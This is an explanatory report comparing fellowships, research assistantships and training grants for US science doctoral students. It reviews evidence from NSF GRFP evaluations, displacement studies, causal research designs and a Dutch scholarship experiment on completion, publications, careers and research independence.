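# Fellowships, research assistantships and training grants: how the way doctoral students are paid affects their work and careers

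## Three ways to pay a doctoral student and why they are hard to compare

Most doctoral students in science and engineering at US universities have their tuition paid for them and receive an income while they take courses, join a research group and write a dissertation. A fellowship is an award to a named student, who can usually choose the supervisor and topic and owes no work in return. A research assistantship (RA) pays a student's salary and tuition from a professor's research grant in exchange for work on that grant's project. A training grant goes to a department or program, which picks the students and must provide organized training; each funded place is called a traineeship. Many students also spend time on a teaching assistantship (TA), where the university pays them to teach.

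Funders have to choose among these arrangements, and the choice may affect what students work on, whether they finish and where they go afterwards. The most important US agencies here are the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Private funders face the same choice, including philanthropies that pay for doctorates in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

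In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress directed NSF to commission an independent study comparing how funding mechanisms affect graduate students, to recommend a balance among them, and to publish by August 2023. As of March 2026, NSF had not set a timeline for the study, according to *STEM*, an April 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The existing evidence comes from separate studies of particular programs, and it takes some care to see what each one compares.

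### Following the money

| | Fellowship | Research assistantship | Training grant | Teaching assistantship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies for the money | The student | The professor | The university, for a program | Nobody; it is part of the university's budget |
| Who selects the student | The funder | The professor | The program's director | The department |
| Who chooses the topic | Mostly the student | Mostly the professor | Student and supervisor, within the program's field | Student and supervisor |
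| Work owed | None | Research on the grant's project | None, but full-time training | Teaching |
| Does the money move with the student? | Usually | No | No | No |
| Who must find new money if it stops | The student's university or supervisor | The professor, and failing that the student | The program | The department |

The best-known American fellowship is the NSF Graduate Research Fellowship Program (GRFP), which dates from 1952. NSF is taking applications for about 1,500 new awards in its 2027 competition. Students apply directly, and only final-year undergraduates, graduates who have not started further study, and first-year graduate students are eligible. A fellow gets three years of support to use within five years, at $37,000 a year for living costs, and the university gets $16,000 a year in place of tuition and fees. NSF pays the money through the university, but fellows can transfer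 elsewhere after the first year and keep the award. NSF requires no service and says the purpose is to give fellows the freedom to pursue their own research ideas. In practice, a fellow still needs a willing supervisor and, in a laboratory science, equipment that somebody else's grant probably bought.

A research assistantship is a job. Under *Scholarships, student aid costs, and tuition remission*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, a university can charge a student's pay and tuition to a federal grant only if the payment is "conditioned explicitly upon the performance of necessary work" for the grant. According to guidance from Kansas State University, NIH research grants may not pay for fellowships or stipends, even when these would appear to benefit the project. So a professor who wants to free a good student from project work generally cannot use the project's grant to do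 it. The federal regulation also requires the work to relate to the student's degree. The paid work and the dissertation are often the same research, which makes an assistantship more like a fellowship.

With a training grant, a university program decides which students to fund, rather than a national funder or an individual professor. Under NIH's *Eligibility* rules for its institutional training grants (the main type is the T32), the university applies on behalf of a program, and a program director selects the trainees and takes responsibility for the training. Trainees commit to the training full time, generally at least 40 hours a week, but NIH does not treat their stipend as pay for services.

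The arrangements also expose students to different risks of losing their funding. If a supervisor's grant ends, a fellow keeps an income for as long as the award lasts and can take it to another group. An RA in the same laboratory depends on the professor finding other money. Fellowships also carry some risk, since three years of support rarely cover a whole doctorate and the student needs other funding for the rest. One person told GAO that they had unexpectedly lost funding in the middle of a program and begun applying for jobs outside the United States. Of the 72 graduate and postdoctoral researchers who answered GAO's questionnaire, 25 said that funding stability had made them less likely to stay in federally funded research. They were not a representative sample, so the figure shows only that some researchers have this concern.

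### How many students are on each

NSF's statistical office, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), produces the standard count by surveying every US university that grants research degrees in science, engineering and certain health fields. The 2024 figures below come from its *Primary mechanism of support for full-time graduate students*, which counts each student under one main mechanism.

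| Main mechanism, 2024 | All full-time graduate students | Doctoral students | Doctoral, computer science | Doctoral, biological and biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 596,638 | 274,601 | 20,604 | 58,675 |
| Fellowship | 8.5% | 15.0% | 12.5% | 18.2% |
| Research assistantship | 22.9% | 41.5% | 44.1% | 47.1% |
| Teaching assistantship | 14.5% | 23.5% | 25.7% | 13.2% |
| Traineeship | 2.0% | 3.5% | 1.5% | 9.8% |
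| Self-support | 41.1% | 8.8% | 10.1% | 4.1% |
| Other | 11.0% | 7.7% | 6.1% | 7.6% |

The first column, which people tend to quote, is misleading about doctorates because more than half of those 596,638 students are on master's degrees, and 69% of the master's students support themselves. Among doctoral students, the RA is by far the most common arrangement, and its lead is growing. In the 1975–2024 series in NCSES's *Primary mechanism of support for full-time graduate students*, the RA share rose from 36.9% in 2017 to 41.5% in 2024, while the TA share fell from 27.2% to 23.5%.

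About 59% of doctoral students on traineeships are in the biological and biomedical sciences, and only 310 are in computer science. For many students, a fellowship replaces a teaching assistantship. In mathematics and statistics, 57% of doctoral students rely mainly on teaching assistantships for support, so a fellowship there usually frees a student from teaching. In engineering, where 57% are on research assistantships, it more often frees a student from working on a professor's project.

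The survey's categories are also looser than the definitions above. In NCSES's *Survey of Graduate Students and Postdoctorates in Science and Engineering* (2026), an RA is any award whose holder has mainly research duties, regardless of who pays. A fellowship is any competitive award that requires no work, so universities' own fellowships count. The GRFP would support around 4,500 students at a time, assuming 1,500 new awards a year with three years of pay each, compared with 41,065 doctoral students whose main support is a fellowship.

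Most students also receive more than one type of support. NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients' sources of financial support, by broad field of doctorate* reports what new PhDs had received at any point in their studies. Of the 41,378 people who earned science and engineering doctorates in 2024 and answered the question, 74.5% had held an RA, 68.9% a TA, 66.8% a fellowship or scholarship and 4.9% a traineeship. These shares add up to 215%, so graduates had received an average of more than two of the four types. A study that compares "fellows" with "research assistants" is therefore usually comparing people who had different mixtures of the same types of support.

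### What could differ, and why

Four outcomes matter for judging these arrangements.

Independence is how much say students have over their topic, supervisor and methods, and later whether they run a line of research separate from their supervisor's. Completion is whether they earn the doctorate and how long it takes. Research output is what they publish and how much other researchers cite it. Later career covers the jobs they take, especially whether they stay in research and whether they win their own grants.

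The outcomes used to compare types of funding can conflict. A student who starts a new topic alone may publish less in the first few years than one who joins a working project and shares authorship with a team. Comparing output or careers only among students who finish can also mislead. If a fellowship keeps some struggling students from dropping out, it adds weaker researchers to the finishers and can lower their average output, even though nobody did worse because of it.

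Any award also combines several things, and we can't tell from a difference in outcomes which of them mattered. Money may be the least important difference between fellows and RAs. GAO collected pay data from 48 large research universities and found that the median salary of graduate researchers on federal grants was about $36,000 in 2025, compared with the GRFP's $37,000 stipend. RAs may even get better benefits, since some universities give health insurance or paid leave to students they class as employees but not to fellows.

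How much free time a fellowship adds depends on how the student would otherwise be paid. A former TA gets back the hours spent teaching. A former RA may gain little time, because the paid work was already dissertation research, but gains choice of topic. A national award also brings prestige, whether or not the money changes anything. NSF gives some prestige without money, through honorable mentions for good applicants who do not get a fellowship. Training grants in particular offer organized training, meaning courses, seminars and supervision beyond one laboratory.

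*Reinventing postgraduate training in the plant sciences* recommends giving more grants directly to trainees, partly because students who bring their own money have more power to choose a good mentor, which gives universities a reason to compete for them. *Graduate Education Funding*, from the Association of American Universities, instead credits research assistantships with ensuring the supervisor's "focused interest" in the student's research, along with supplies and equipment. *Illuminating systematic differences in no job offers for STEM doctoral recipients* argues that professors have more to gain from training and managing a research assistant than a student with outside money, because the assistant's work feeds directly into the professor's own output. Both arguments are plausible, but these sources don't measure the effects they describe.

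Applying for a fellowship may itself be useful. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, a study of NIH postdoctoral fellowships, links the awards to later work as an independent researcher but cannot determine which component is responsible. One possibility it discusses is that writing the proposal helps, because a young scientist has to set out and defend an idea. If so, unsuccessful applicants also got part of the benefit, and comparing them with winners would miss that part.

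### Selection and displacement: an invented example

Suppose 1,000 students start doctorates and all apply for a fellowship. Of these, 400 are strong students, 80% of whom will finish whether or not they get one. The other 600 have a 50% chance of finishing. A selection panel picks 200 fellows, of whom 160 are strong and 40 are not.

Among the 200 fellows, 128 of the strong students and 20 of the others finish, for a total of 148, or 74%. The remaining 800 students include 240 strong ones, of whom 192 finish, and 560 others, of whom 280 finish. That is 472 out of 800, or 59%. The fellows' completion rate is 15 percentage points higher, but the same 620 people would finish if the funder cancelled the program. The whole gap is a selection effect, meaning that it exists because the panel chose stronger students.

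The money might have no effect because of displacement, which means that the fellowship replaces support the student would have had anyway. In this example, all 200 fellows already had offers of a research or teaching assistantship at about the same pay, so the fellowship left them roughly where they would have been without it. The university, meanwhile, no longer has to pay those 200 students. If it spends the savings on admitting more students, the program does produce extra doctorates, but they won't show up in a comparison of fellows with non-fellows because the extra students aren't fellows. If it spends the savings on something else, that is what the funder has paid for.

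Ehrenberg, Rees and Brewer (1993), in *How Would Universities Respond to Increased Federal Support for Graduate Students?*, estimated how much outside funding displaces universities' own support. Using data from about 200 universities for 1983 and 1984, they related changes in the number of science and engineering students on outside money to changes in the number on the university's own money. They looked at changes within each university because rich research universities tend to have many students on both kinds of funding, which would distort a comparison between universities. For every 100 additional students on outside funds, universities supported 22 or 23 fewer with their own money, for a net gain of 77 or 78 supported students.

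The offset varied widely around the average. It was about 48 per 100 in the physical sciences and about 10 in mathematics, and it appeared only at the largest research universities. Ehrenberg and colleagues warn that the figures may be too high, because their data record only each student's main source of support. A student who keeps a university tuition waiver and adds a slightly larger federal stipend appears in the data as someone the university has stopped supporting. On the other hand, the estimate covers only universities' own money, so it leaves out fellowships that replace an RA on a federal grant, which is now the likelier case in many fields. The data are also four decades old, so the study is better evidence that displacement is real and partial than of its exact size.

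Outside fellowships can free up university money, but they can also lead a university to spend more of its own money on a student. Many pay less than a student costs, and under the University of Oregon's *Institutional Support for External Pre-doctoral Fellowships and Training Grants*, students can request university funds to fill the gap. Universities must also cover any tuition above $16,000 for GRFP fellows.

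Factors other than talent, such as citizenship, can affect how a student is funded. GRFP fellowships and NIH traineeships are open only to US citizens, nationals and permanent residents, so everyone else needs other support. In NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients' primary source of financial support*, 53.6% of 2024 science and engineering graduates on temporary visas had relied mainly on an RA, traineeship or similar position, compared with 35.4% of citizens and permanent residents. Only 17.4% of those on temporary visas had relied mainly on fellowships or scholarships, compared with 27.6% of citizens and permanent residents. A raw comparison of the careers of RAs and fellows therefore partly reflects differences between foreign and American graduates, who face different rules about where they can work.

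### Three ways around the problem

The cleanest test would be a lottery among qualified applicants. Failing that, researchers mostly use one of three substitutes.

Matching pairs each fellow with a student who had no fellowship but was in the same field, at the same type of university, and had similar grades. In the invented example, a researcher who could see which students were strong would compare strong fellows with strong non-fellows, find that 80% of each finished, and correctly conclude that the fellowship had no effect. But the panel read recommendation letters and research plans, while the researcher typically has only grades and test scores. Any differences between students that only the panel could see remain in the comparison and look like an effect of the money.

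An instrumental variable is an outside influence that changes how students are paid but is unrelated to how good they are. A department's luck with grants might be one. Suppose 60% of entrants get RAs in years when grant money is plentiful and 40% in years when it is scarce, and that 70% of entrants from the plentiful years finish, against 68% from the scarce years. RAs rise by 20 points and completion by 2, so the implied effect of an RA is 2 divided by 0.20, or 10 points. This estimate applies only to students whose funding depended on the department's luck, not to those who would have had an RA in any year. It also assumes that plentiful years affect completion only through RAs, which is often doubtful because the same grants may pay for better equipment or attract better applicants.

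Regression discontinuity works where a funder scores applicants and draws a line. If everyone who scores 80 or above gets the award, people at 79 and 81 should be nearly identical apart from the money. The researcher plots outcomes against scores and looks for a jump at the line. In the invented example there would be none. Of the three designs this one needs the least faith, but it has its own limits. It is informative about borderline applicants, not the stars at the top of the list. It needs a lot of people near the line, or the estimate will be too noisy to use. And applicants who just miss usually find other support, so the result measures the award against the next-best offer and not against having no funding at all. (For a funder deciding whether to create an award, that is arguably the right comparison.)

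How well the design works also depends on how strictly the funder follows its scores. NSF considers applicants' academic level and the geographic spread of awards as well as merit, so the GRFP has no perfectly sharp cutoff. Fellows are usually compared with applicants who received honorable mentions. These applicants are close to the winners, but reviewers still placed them lower, and an honorable mention also carries some prestige.

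Research assistantships are even harder to study this way. A professor who hires a research assistant keeps no national ranking of the students who were not hired, so researchers cannot compare students just above and just below a cutoff. Research on assistantships, the most common way of paying for a doctorate, therefore has to rely on matching and instrumental variables.

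## NSF Graduate Research Fellowships: winners compared with near-winners

NSF publishes the names of the GRFP's honorable mentions as well as its fellows, so researchers can look up both groups years later and compare who finished, what they published and where they went to work. The studies broadly agree that fellows are a few percentage points more likely than honorable mentions to earn the doctorate, take about as long to finish and publish somewhat more. It is less clear how much of this the fellowship causes.

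### The award and its changing size

A full fellowship pays $37,000 a year to the student and $16,000 a year to the university for three years (NSF, *About GRFP*), so it costs NSF up to $159,000. The number of new fellowships has varied widely. Grant Witness, a project that tracks changes to federal research funding, counts 2,555 in 2023 and 2,036 in 2024. In 2025 NSF chose 1,000 fellows, then added 500 two months later. For 2026 NSF (2026) announced 2,500 awards from nearly 14,000 applicants, and Scientific American's *NSF awards record number of coveted Ph.D. fellowships in surprise move* (2026) put the final count at 2,599, the most ever. The 1,500 awards planned for 2027 match the president's budget request (Zhang, 2026, *NSF Graduate Research Fellowships Expected to Fall Next Year*), though Congress could still fund more.

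The 2025 cut came even though NSF committed more money to the program that year, $387 million compared with $228 million in 2024, according to Grant Witness. NSF had started setting aside money for all three years of each new fellowship at once, instead of one year at a time. A fellow costs the same either way, but during the changeover a funder has to pay for the later years of old fellowships and all the years of new ones from the same budget.

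NSF has also given priority to some fields. Most of the 500 late awards in 2025 went to areas the administration favors, such as AI and quantum science. Scientific American reported that in 2026, 103 awards were for AI or machine learning, up 17% on the year before, and 53 were for quantum science, up 39%. But the total number of awards rose by 73%, so the share going to AI fell from about 6% to 4%. Some AI research is probably listed under other labels, such as robotics. Biology got 19% of the awards, up from 14% in 2025 but below its usual 21–27%. NSF has stopped accepting second-year doctoral students, and for 2027 it has also excluded research on science education. Today's fellows are therefore a somewhat different group from those in the studies below, who all applied by 2011.

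### What NSF's own evaluations found

According to *Evaluation of the National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship Program* (Bartolone, Halverson and colleagues, 2014), reviewers put the applicants they would fund into a top group and a second group. Applicants in the top group get fellowships. NSF gives fellowships to some of the second group and honorable mentions to the rest, so researchers can compare winners and near-winners who had the same rating. Chapman and McCauley made this comparison in 1993 for people who had applied between 1967 and 1976, and found that the award raised degree completion in most fields.

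Goldsmith, Presley and Cooley (2002), in *Key Findings and Implications for Policy and Practice*, evaluated the program for fellows chosen from 1979 to 1993. They compared fellows with honorable mentions, and with classmates in biochemistry, economics, mathematics and mechanical engineering at 16 universities. Fellows who finished took about 5.5 years on average, the same as their classmates. Professors often believed that the fellowship shortened the degree, which the evaluators called "more perception than reality". Fellows were slightly quicker than honorable mentions, with about two-thirds finishing within six years, compared with 62% of honorable mentions from the 1984–1988 competitions. Some fellows told the evaluators that they had used their freedom to take more courses or do more research.

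The classmates were a demanding comparison group because most fellows attend highly ranked programs, where the other students are also well funded, often by other major fellowships. Goldsmith and colleagues found no significant difference between fellows and classmates in early career productivity. In economics, 61% of fellows held tenure-track jobs, compared with 35% of their classmates, but about half of those classmates were international students, who face a different job market. The career comparisons were also small, with 15 to 44 people in each group. In departments that rely heavily on teaching assistantships, the evaluators found that fellows taught less than their classmates and had more time for courses and research.

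The 2014 evaluation, by the research organization NORC at the University of Chicago, was much larger. In 2012, Bartolone and colleagues surveyed people from the 1994–2011 competitions and got answers from 7,014 fellows and 3,199 honorable mentions, a response rate of 78%. For their main estimates, they left out the top-group fellows and estimated each remaining person's chance of winning from their background. They then gave extra weight to fellows who had looked unlikely to win and honorable mentions who had looked likely to win, so that the two groups resembled each other on everything in the model.

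The table shows completion rates from both evaluations, before any such weighting.

| Share earning a PhD | Top-group fellows | Second-group fellows | Honorable mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–1988 competitions, within 11 years (Goldsmith and colleagues) | 72–75% | 65–69% | 63–65% |
| Started by 2002, within 10 years (Bartolone and colleagues) | 83.8% | 81.6% | 77.9% |

Second-group fellows finished more often than honorable mentions in both periods, by roughly 2 to 4 percentage points. Both groups finished more often than doctoral students in general. In national data that Bartolone and colleagues cite, between 55% and 64% of doctoral students finish within ten years, depending on the field. Fellows' completion rate was about 20 points higher, but most of that difference can't be credited to the fellowship, because honorable mentions finished nearly as often without it.

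The completion gap in the 2014 evaluation was statistically significant after weighting, but its weighted size is unclear, so the raw gap of 3.7 percentage points is the safer figure to use. Bartolone and colleagues report the weighted gap as a standardized difference of 0.44. With completion rates near 80%, that would be 17 or 18 points, and weighting seems unlikely to have increased the gap that much. If the 0.44 is instead a coefficient from a logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes, it implies a gain of 6 or 7 points.

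The average also hides large differences between fields.

| PhD within 10 years | Second-group fellows | Honorable mentions | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 77.7% | 61.6% | +16.1 |
| Engineering | 72.6% | 61.2% | +11.4 |
| Geosciences | 82.9% | 72.0% | +10.9 |
| Psychology | 92.5% | 86.7% | +5.8 |
| Social sciences | 77.9% | 73.4% | +4.5 |
| Physics and astronomy | 86.0% | 84.5% | +1.5 |
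| Mathematics | 83.0% | 82.3% | +0.7 |
| Life sciences | 88.7% | 89.1% | −0.4 |
| Chemistry | 92.2% | 93.2% | −1.0 |

These differences are mostly largest in fields where many honorable mentions don't finish, although none is statistically significant on its own and the computer science groups are small. Computer science and engineering students can leave with a master's degree for a well-paid job, so a fellowship might persuade more of them to stay. In chemistry, more than nine in ten finish whether or not they win one. Selection could produce the same pattern if reviewers in engineering and computer science preferred applicants who seemed set on a doctorate. Relief from teaching does not explain the pattern well, because mathematics relies heavily on teaching assistantships and shows almost no gap.

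The gap in completion rates between second-group fellows and honorable mentions was larger among men (84.7% against 77.6%) than among women (79.6% against 78.6%). In their regression models, however, Bartolone and colleagues found no sign that the award affected women's completion differently from men's.

Like the earlier evaluators, they found no effect on the time graduates took to finish. Second-group fellows from the 1999–2004 competitions took 5.99 years on average, and honorable mentions took 6.05. The fellowship seems to keep a few people from leaving without speeding up the rest.

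Fellows published no more journal articles than honorable mentions during the doctorate, but afterwards they published more and won more grants. Both later effects were fairly small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. Fellows were no more likely to have research as a main part of their job. If the fellowship worked by freeing time for research, we would expect fellows to publish more during the doctorate, when they had the extra time. A delayed effect fits better with prestige or with projects that take longer to produce results, but fellows may also have been stronger researchers from the start.

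People sometimes quote simpler numbers from the same survey, which Le and Bartolone (2015) published in a short brief, *Employment and Professional Productivity of Graduate Research Fellowship Program Fellows (1994–2011)*. Fellows had written an average of 6.45 refereed articles since graduate school, compared with 4.88 for honorable mentions. They had also won more grants (an average of 1.74 against 1.32), and more of them worked in higher education (54.8% against 50.7%). These figures include the top-group fellows and are not adjusted for background. The fellows had also been out of graduate school longer. About 36% of them came from the 1994–1998 competitions, compared with at most 29% of the honorable mentions, because NSF gave out relatively few honorable mentions in those years. With the same mix of competition years as the honorable mentions, the fellows would have averaged about 5.6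 articles, so more than half of the gap in articles comes from their having had more time to write them.

### Matched fellows and honorable mentions, 1995–2005

In *Training across the academy*, Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino (2021) followed 1,836 fellows and 1,842 honorable mentions from five years before the award to ten years after it. For their main results, they searched dissertation records, a publication database and the web for each person rather than relying on a survey.

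The researchers first matched each fellow with up to two honorable mention recipients of the same gender, in the same graduate department, who had gone to a similar type of undergraduate college and applied at about the same time. Matching within departments matters because a fellow in a leading chemistry department has advantages unrelated to the fellowship. After collecting more data, they matched the groups again on a longer list of characteristics, including whether the student had already published. They then adjusted for remaining differences, such as the program's rank and size.

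| Outcome | Fellows | Honorable mentions | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed a PhD | 87% | 82% | +2.5 points |
| First job: any research position | 86% | 87% | No significant difference |
| First job: postdoctoral position | 47% | 41% | +5.7 points |
| First job: academic research position | 54% | 48% | +4.3 points |
| First job: tenure-track position | 11% | 11% | No significant difference |

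The adjusted completion gain is half the raw gap, with a margin of error that runs from about 0.7 to 4.3 points. The estimate may be a little too low. The regression covers only 2,855 of the 3,678 people, presumably because the others lacked data on something it adjusts for, such as the adviser's gender, which is hard to find out for a student who left without writing a dissertation. If dropouts are missing more often than finishers, the estimate leaves out some of the fellowship's effect on dropping out.

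The fellowship seems to have made people more likely to do research at a university, but not more likely to go into research overall, which about 86% of both groups did. Whether this is a benefit depends on the funder's goals. A postdoctoral position is temporary and may only delay someone who wants to work in an industrial laboratory, but it is often a necessary step toward becoming a professor. The tenure-track result is inconclusive partly because few scientists go straight from a doctorate to a tenure-track job, so a study of first jobs would miss most of those who eventually get one.

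For their main publication result, Graddy-Reed and colleagues report that the award added 0.029 "author-weighted" publications, compared with an average of 0.26. They calculated this measure by dividing a student's total number of articles by the total number of authors on them. A student with five articles by four authors each scores 5 divided by 20, or 0.25, and a student with ten such articles also scores 0.25. The measure therefore goes up when a student publishes for the first time or works in smaller teams, but not when a student publishes more papers with the same number of authors.

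The plain count of publications is easier to interpret, and it shows fellows with about 0.6 more publications, averaged over the ten years after the award. Because the gap builds up over time, this is consistent with the larger raw difference at the end of the ten years, when fellows had 5.9 articles and honorable mentions had 4.6. Fellows' articles also received about 4.5 more citations each within five years, compared with an average of 32.

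The results were weaker for the most productive students. Graddy-Reed and colleagues looked separately at 184 people in the top tenth of their broad field by number of articles. Among them, the award had no detectable effect on the number of publications, and there was only weak evidence that it increased citations, by about 7.5 per article. This test cannot show that fellowships do not help the best students, because it picks out top performers by what they published over the whole period, including the years after the award. If a fellowship turns an average student into a prolific one, that student joins the top tenth, and a comparison within that group misses the improvement. Among fellows, 12% reached the top tenth of their field, compared with 7% of honorable mentions.

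Dividing students by what they had done before the award is a better way to learn who benefits most. Graddy-Reed and other co-authors did this in a 2018 study of life scientists. Fellows produced about two-thirds of a publication more over ten years, and students who had not published before applying accounted for most of the gain. In a 2019 study, also of life scientists, Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and Eyer found that the award increased men's publications but found no evidence that it increased women's. Neither study explains this difference. The larger 2021 study matched on gender but did not report separate effects for men and women in its main results.

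### How much of the gain comes from the fellowship

Graddy-Reed and colleagues say that their design lets them "approximate" causal effects. The main reason to doubt this is that reviewers rated about half of their fellows above everyone in the comparison group. In the 1994–2004 competitions, about 54% of fellows came from the reviewers' top group, while every honorable mention came from the second. The researchers worked from NSF's public list, which gives names, universities and fields but not ratings, so they could not tell which fellows were in the top group.

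In the NORC figures, top-group and second-group fellows received the same money, but the top group's completion rate was 2.2 points higher, probably because of selection. If 54% of the fellows in a study have that advantage, it adds about 1.2 points to the gap between fellows and honorable mentions, nearly half of the 2.5 points that Graddy-Reed and colleagues found. In the older competitions, where the top group was 6 or 7 points ahead, the same calculation gives more than 3 points. Matching may already have removed some of this effect, but the researchers could not match on the grades, letters and research plans that reviewers saw.

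The researchers also found that the two groups had similar publication records before the award. But this is a weak test for people so early in their careers. Only 8% of the matched fellows and 7% of the honorable mentions had published anything by then, so the groups would look alike on this measure even if one were much more talented.

Comparing only second-group applicants avoids the problem of mixed ratings. NSF may still have picked the more promising people within the group, but it also chose on other grounds. In the NORC sample, 57% of second-group fellows were women, compared with 37% of honorable mentions. Freeman, Chang and Chiang (2009), in *Supporting "The Best and Brightest" in Science and Engineering*, also found that women and minorities were more likely to win than white men with similar attributes. The winners were therefore not necessarily the stronger researchers, and some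 of the honorable mentions may have had better academic records. This makes it more believable that the fellowship caused the second-group gap of 2 to 4 points, although the figures are unadjusted.

Another test holds the adviser constant. Graddy-Reed and colleagues found 885 students whose advisers had supervised both a fellow and an honorable mention. The effects on publications and citations were still there, and the citation effect was larger, at 6.6 per article. Better supervisors therefore don't explain the result. The test can't rule out that the fellows were better students, and it covers an unusually successful group, 95% of whom finished. (Fellows were also more likely than honorable mentions to publish with their advisers, so the award does not seem to have cut them off from supervision.)

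Even if the whole gain is real, it is not the effect of a fellowship compared with a research assistantship. Graddy-Reed and colleagues assume that honorable mentions paid for their studies with research and teaching assistantships, based on their own survey and on how few outside awards exist for new students, but they did not observe each person's funding. Some honorable mentions may well have had other fellowships, as many classmates did in the 2002 evaluation. Fellows also rely on other money. Bartolone and colleagues found that they were as likely as other doctorate recipients to have held an assistantship at some point. So the studies compare students who had three years of GRFP money and a few years of other funding with students who had a mixture of funding. Blume-Kohout and Adhikari compared research assistants directly with fellows and trainees in biomedicine, and found that the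 research assistants were more likely to go into research.

The measured effect also includes any prestige a fellowship carries beyond that of an honorable mention, which Graddy-Reed and colleagues acknowledge they cannot separate from the effect of the money. A new fellowship from an unknown funder would offer the money and freedom without the prestige, so it might have a smaller effect.

A gain of 2 or 3 percentage points in the completion rate still seems the best single estimate. Each comparison suggests about this much, though they cover different decades and have different weaknesses. It is much harder to say how much of the difference in publications would remain if winners and near-winners were perfectly matched.

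### More fellowships or larger ones

A funder with a fixed budget can make more awards or larger ones. Freeman and colleagues studied how this choice affects who applies and who wins, using records of more than 200,000 GRFP applicants from 1952 to 2004. NSF changed the number and value of fellowships many times over that period. The number of awards fluctuated without a trend while the number of science graduates grew, so in the 2000s NSF gave about a third as many fellowships per science graduate as it had from the 1950s to the 1970s.

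Raising the stipend by 10% brings in an estimated 8 to 10% more applications. More people also apply when NSF has recently made more awards per graduate. The average measured skill of the fellows rises when NSF increases the value of each award, but falls when it makes more awards, because it then has to go further down its list of applicants.

For the 2027 competition, 1,500 fellowships at $159,000 each cost $238.5 million. A 10% higher stipend would add $3,700 a year, or $11,100 per fellowship over three years, so the same budget would pay for about 1,400 fellowships, around 100 fewer. If 14,000 people would have applied at the old stipend, about 15,100 to 15,400 would apply at the new one, and the success rate would drop from nearly 11% to about 9%.

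A program can have better fellows on average without having a bigger effect, because a person who would have finished and published anyway improves its record but gains little from the money. The life-science result supports this, since the students who gained most had not yet published. Freeman and colleagues measured applications to one program, and many of the extra applicants whom a larger stipend attracts may already have been planning a doctorate on other funding. Their findings therefore support larger awards if the goal is to attract the strongest applicants, but provide little evidence about which choice produces more or better science.

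The completion results suggest that both options are expensive ways to produce additional doctorates. If a fellowship raises completion by 2.5 percentage points, 1,500 fellowships produce about 38 additional doctorates, at more than $6 million each. That figure overstates the cost, because a fellowship also frees money that a university or professor can spend on another student, and fellows may gain in other ways. Even so, a funder should not justify a general fellowship program for already well-funded students mainly by the additional doctorates it produces.

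Larger awards make more sense in fields where competing fellowships are better. Bartolone and colleagues asked fellows whether other fellowships in their field were more desirable than the GRFP. About a third of those from the 2009–2011 competitions said yes, mainly because other awards paid more or carried more prestige. The share was about half in computer science, engineering and most of the physical sciences, compared with fewer than one in ten in psychology and the social sciences. At the time, the GRFP paid $32,000 a year for three years, while the Department of Energy's fellowship in computational science paid $36,000 a year for four. Even so, fewer than 3% of winners turned the GRFP down.

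The number of awards also affects who applies. Gisèle Muller-Parker, who used to help run the GRFP, told Zhang that the estimate of 1,500 awards for 2027 would make applicants and their fields less diverse, even if NSF ends up making more awards. Later applications have historically been linked to the number of past awards, so the total number of applicants could fall too.

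## Whether fellowships make students more independent

NSF wants its fellows to be independent, which can mean at least four things. Students can choose their own topic. They can choose their supervisor, and leave one who is a bad match. They can do research without the supervisor's help, from forming a hypothesis to writing the paper. After the doctorate, they can lead research with their own grants and staff. Most studies measure only one of these, and few compare students on different types of funding.

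A fellow can spend time on a risky idea that no professor's grant covers. Graddy-Reed and colleagues point out that a professor who doesn't have to raise money to pay a student may have more time to do research with students. But a fellow who is not part of the supervisor's projects may get less of the supervisor's attention and less access to equipment and collaborators. New students often don't know how to design a study, and they usually learn by working on somebody else's. Working outside the supervisor's projects should therefore matter more in laboratory sciences, which rely on teams and expensive equipment, than in social sciences, where many people work alone.

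Graddy-Reed and colleagues found both views when they surveyed fellows, honorable mentions and advisers in 2019. They classified 114 students' comments about the program: 63% were positive, 31% neutral and 7% negative. One fellow said the award had been key to choosing their own research directions, and another said it had allowed riskier work. A third said that their department had not supported their proposal and that, with no contact among fellows, "it felt isolating". This fellow was not complaining about losing access to a supervisor's laboratory. One honorable mention was glad not to have won, because having to raise money had made them independent.

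The 7% is about eight people, and only a third of the students who received the survey answered it. Students also had many reasons besides independence to like the program, such as the money, so the percentages are weak evidence of whether fellows had more freedom.

### Choosing a topic

The most direct comparison comes from the Netherlands, where universities employ most doctoral candidates on fixed-term contracts. In 2016, the government began an experiment that let universities give some candidates a scholarship instead. Only the University of Groningen took part on a large scale. Its scholarship students wrote their own proposals and found their own supervisors, according to the university's *UG observes rules in PhD Scholarship experiment* (2016).

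Jongbloed, Kaiser and Kottmann (2019) carried out the interim evaluation. At Groningen, 37% of scholarship students had almost complete freedom in their research, compared with 12% of employed candidates, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Minister wishes to extend experiment involving PhD scholarship students after all*. ResearchNed's final evaluation, *Eindevaluatie experiment promotieonderwijs* (2022), found that scholarship students felt freer to choose a topic but had no more autonomy in their daily work, according to DUB's *Minister Dijkgraaf draws a line under student PhDs*.

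The Dutch PhD candidates' network, PNN, disputes that the scholarships gave students more freedom. In PNN's *Scholarship PhD candidates do not experience more freedom in their research*, a survey of 1,601 candidates, scholarship holders reported no more freedom than employees, either at Groningen or elsewhere. PNN also noted that supervisors said they did not give scholarship students more freedom, even over the topic. It objected that the interim evaluation had compared candidates with different sources of income, when the experiment was meant to test the effect of being a student instead of an employee. That criticism is fair, but comparing sources of income is more useful to a funder choosing how to pay students.

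Scholarship students at Groningen probably had more say over their topics, because they had to propose one. But this may be due more to the admission rule than to the scholarship. A university could also ask employed candidates to write their own proposals, and a funder could limit fellowships to topics on a list. Candidates who already had their own idea may also have been more likely to apply for a scholarship. Verhoeven and Admiraal (2020), in *Critical review van het rapport “Het experiment Promotieonderwijs”*, judged the interim evaluation scientifically sound but advised applying its conclusions only to the groups it had studied.

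The lack of any difference in daily autonomy is less surprising if most doctoral candidates already have a lot of it. Glorieux, Spruyt and van Tienoven (2025), in *Both a Blessing and a Curse*, spoke to 42 candidates in Belgium, including teaching assistants, holders of personal grants and people on project funding. The candidates were mostly free to decide how to organize and carry out their research, but had less freedom over its topic. Many experienced this freedom as chaos, with unclear expectations and too little support from supervisors.

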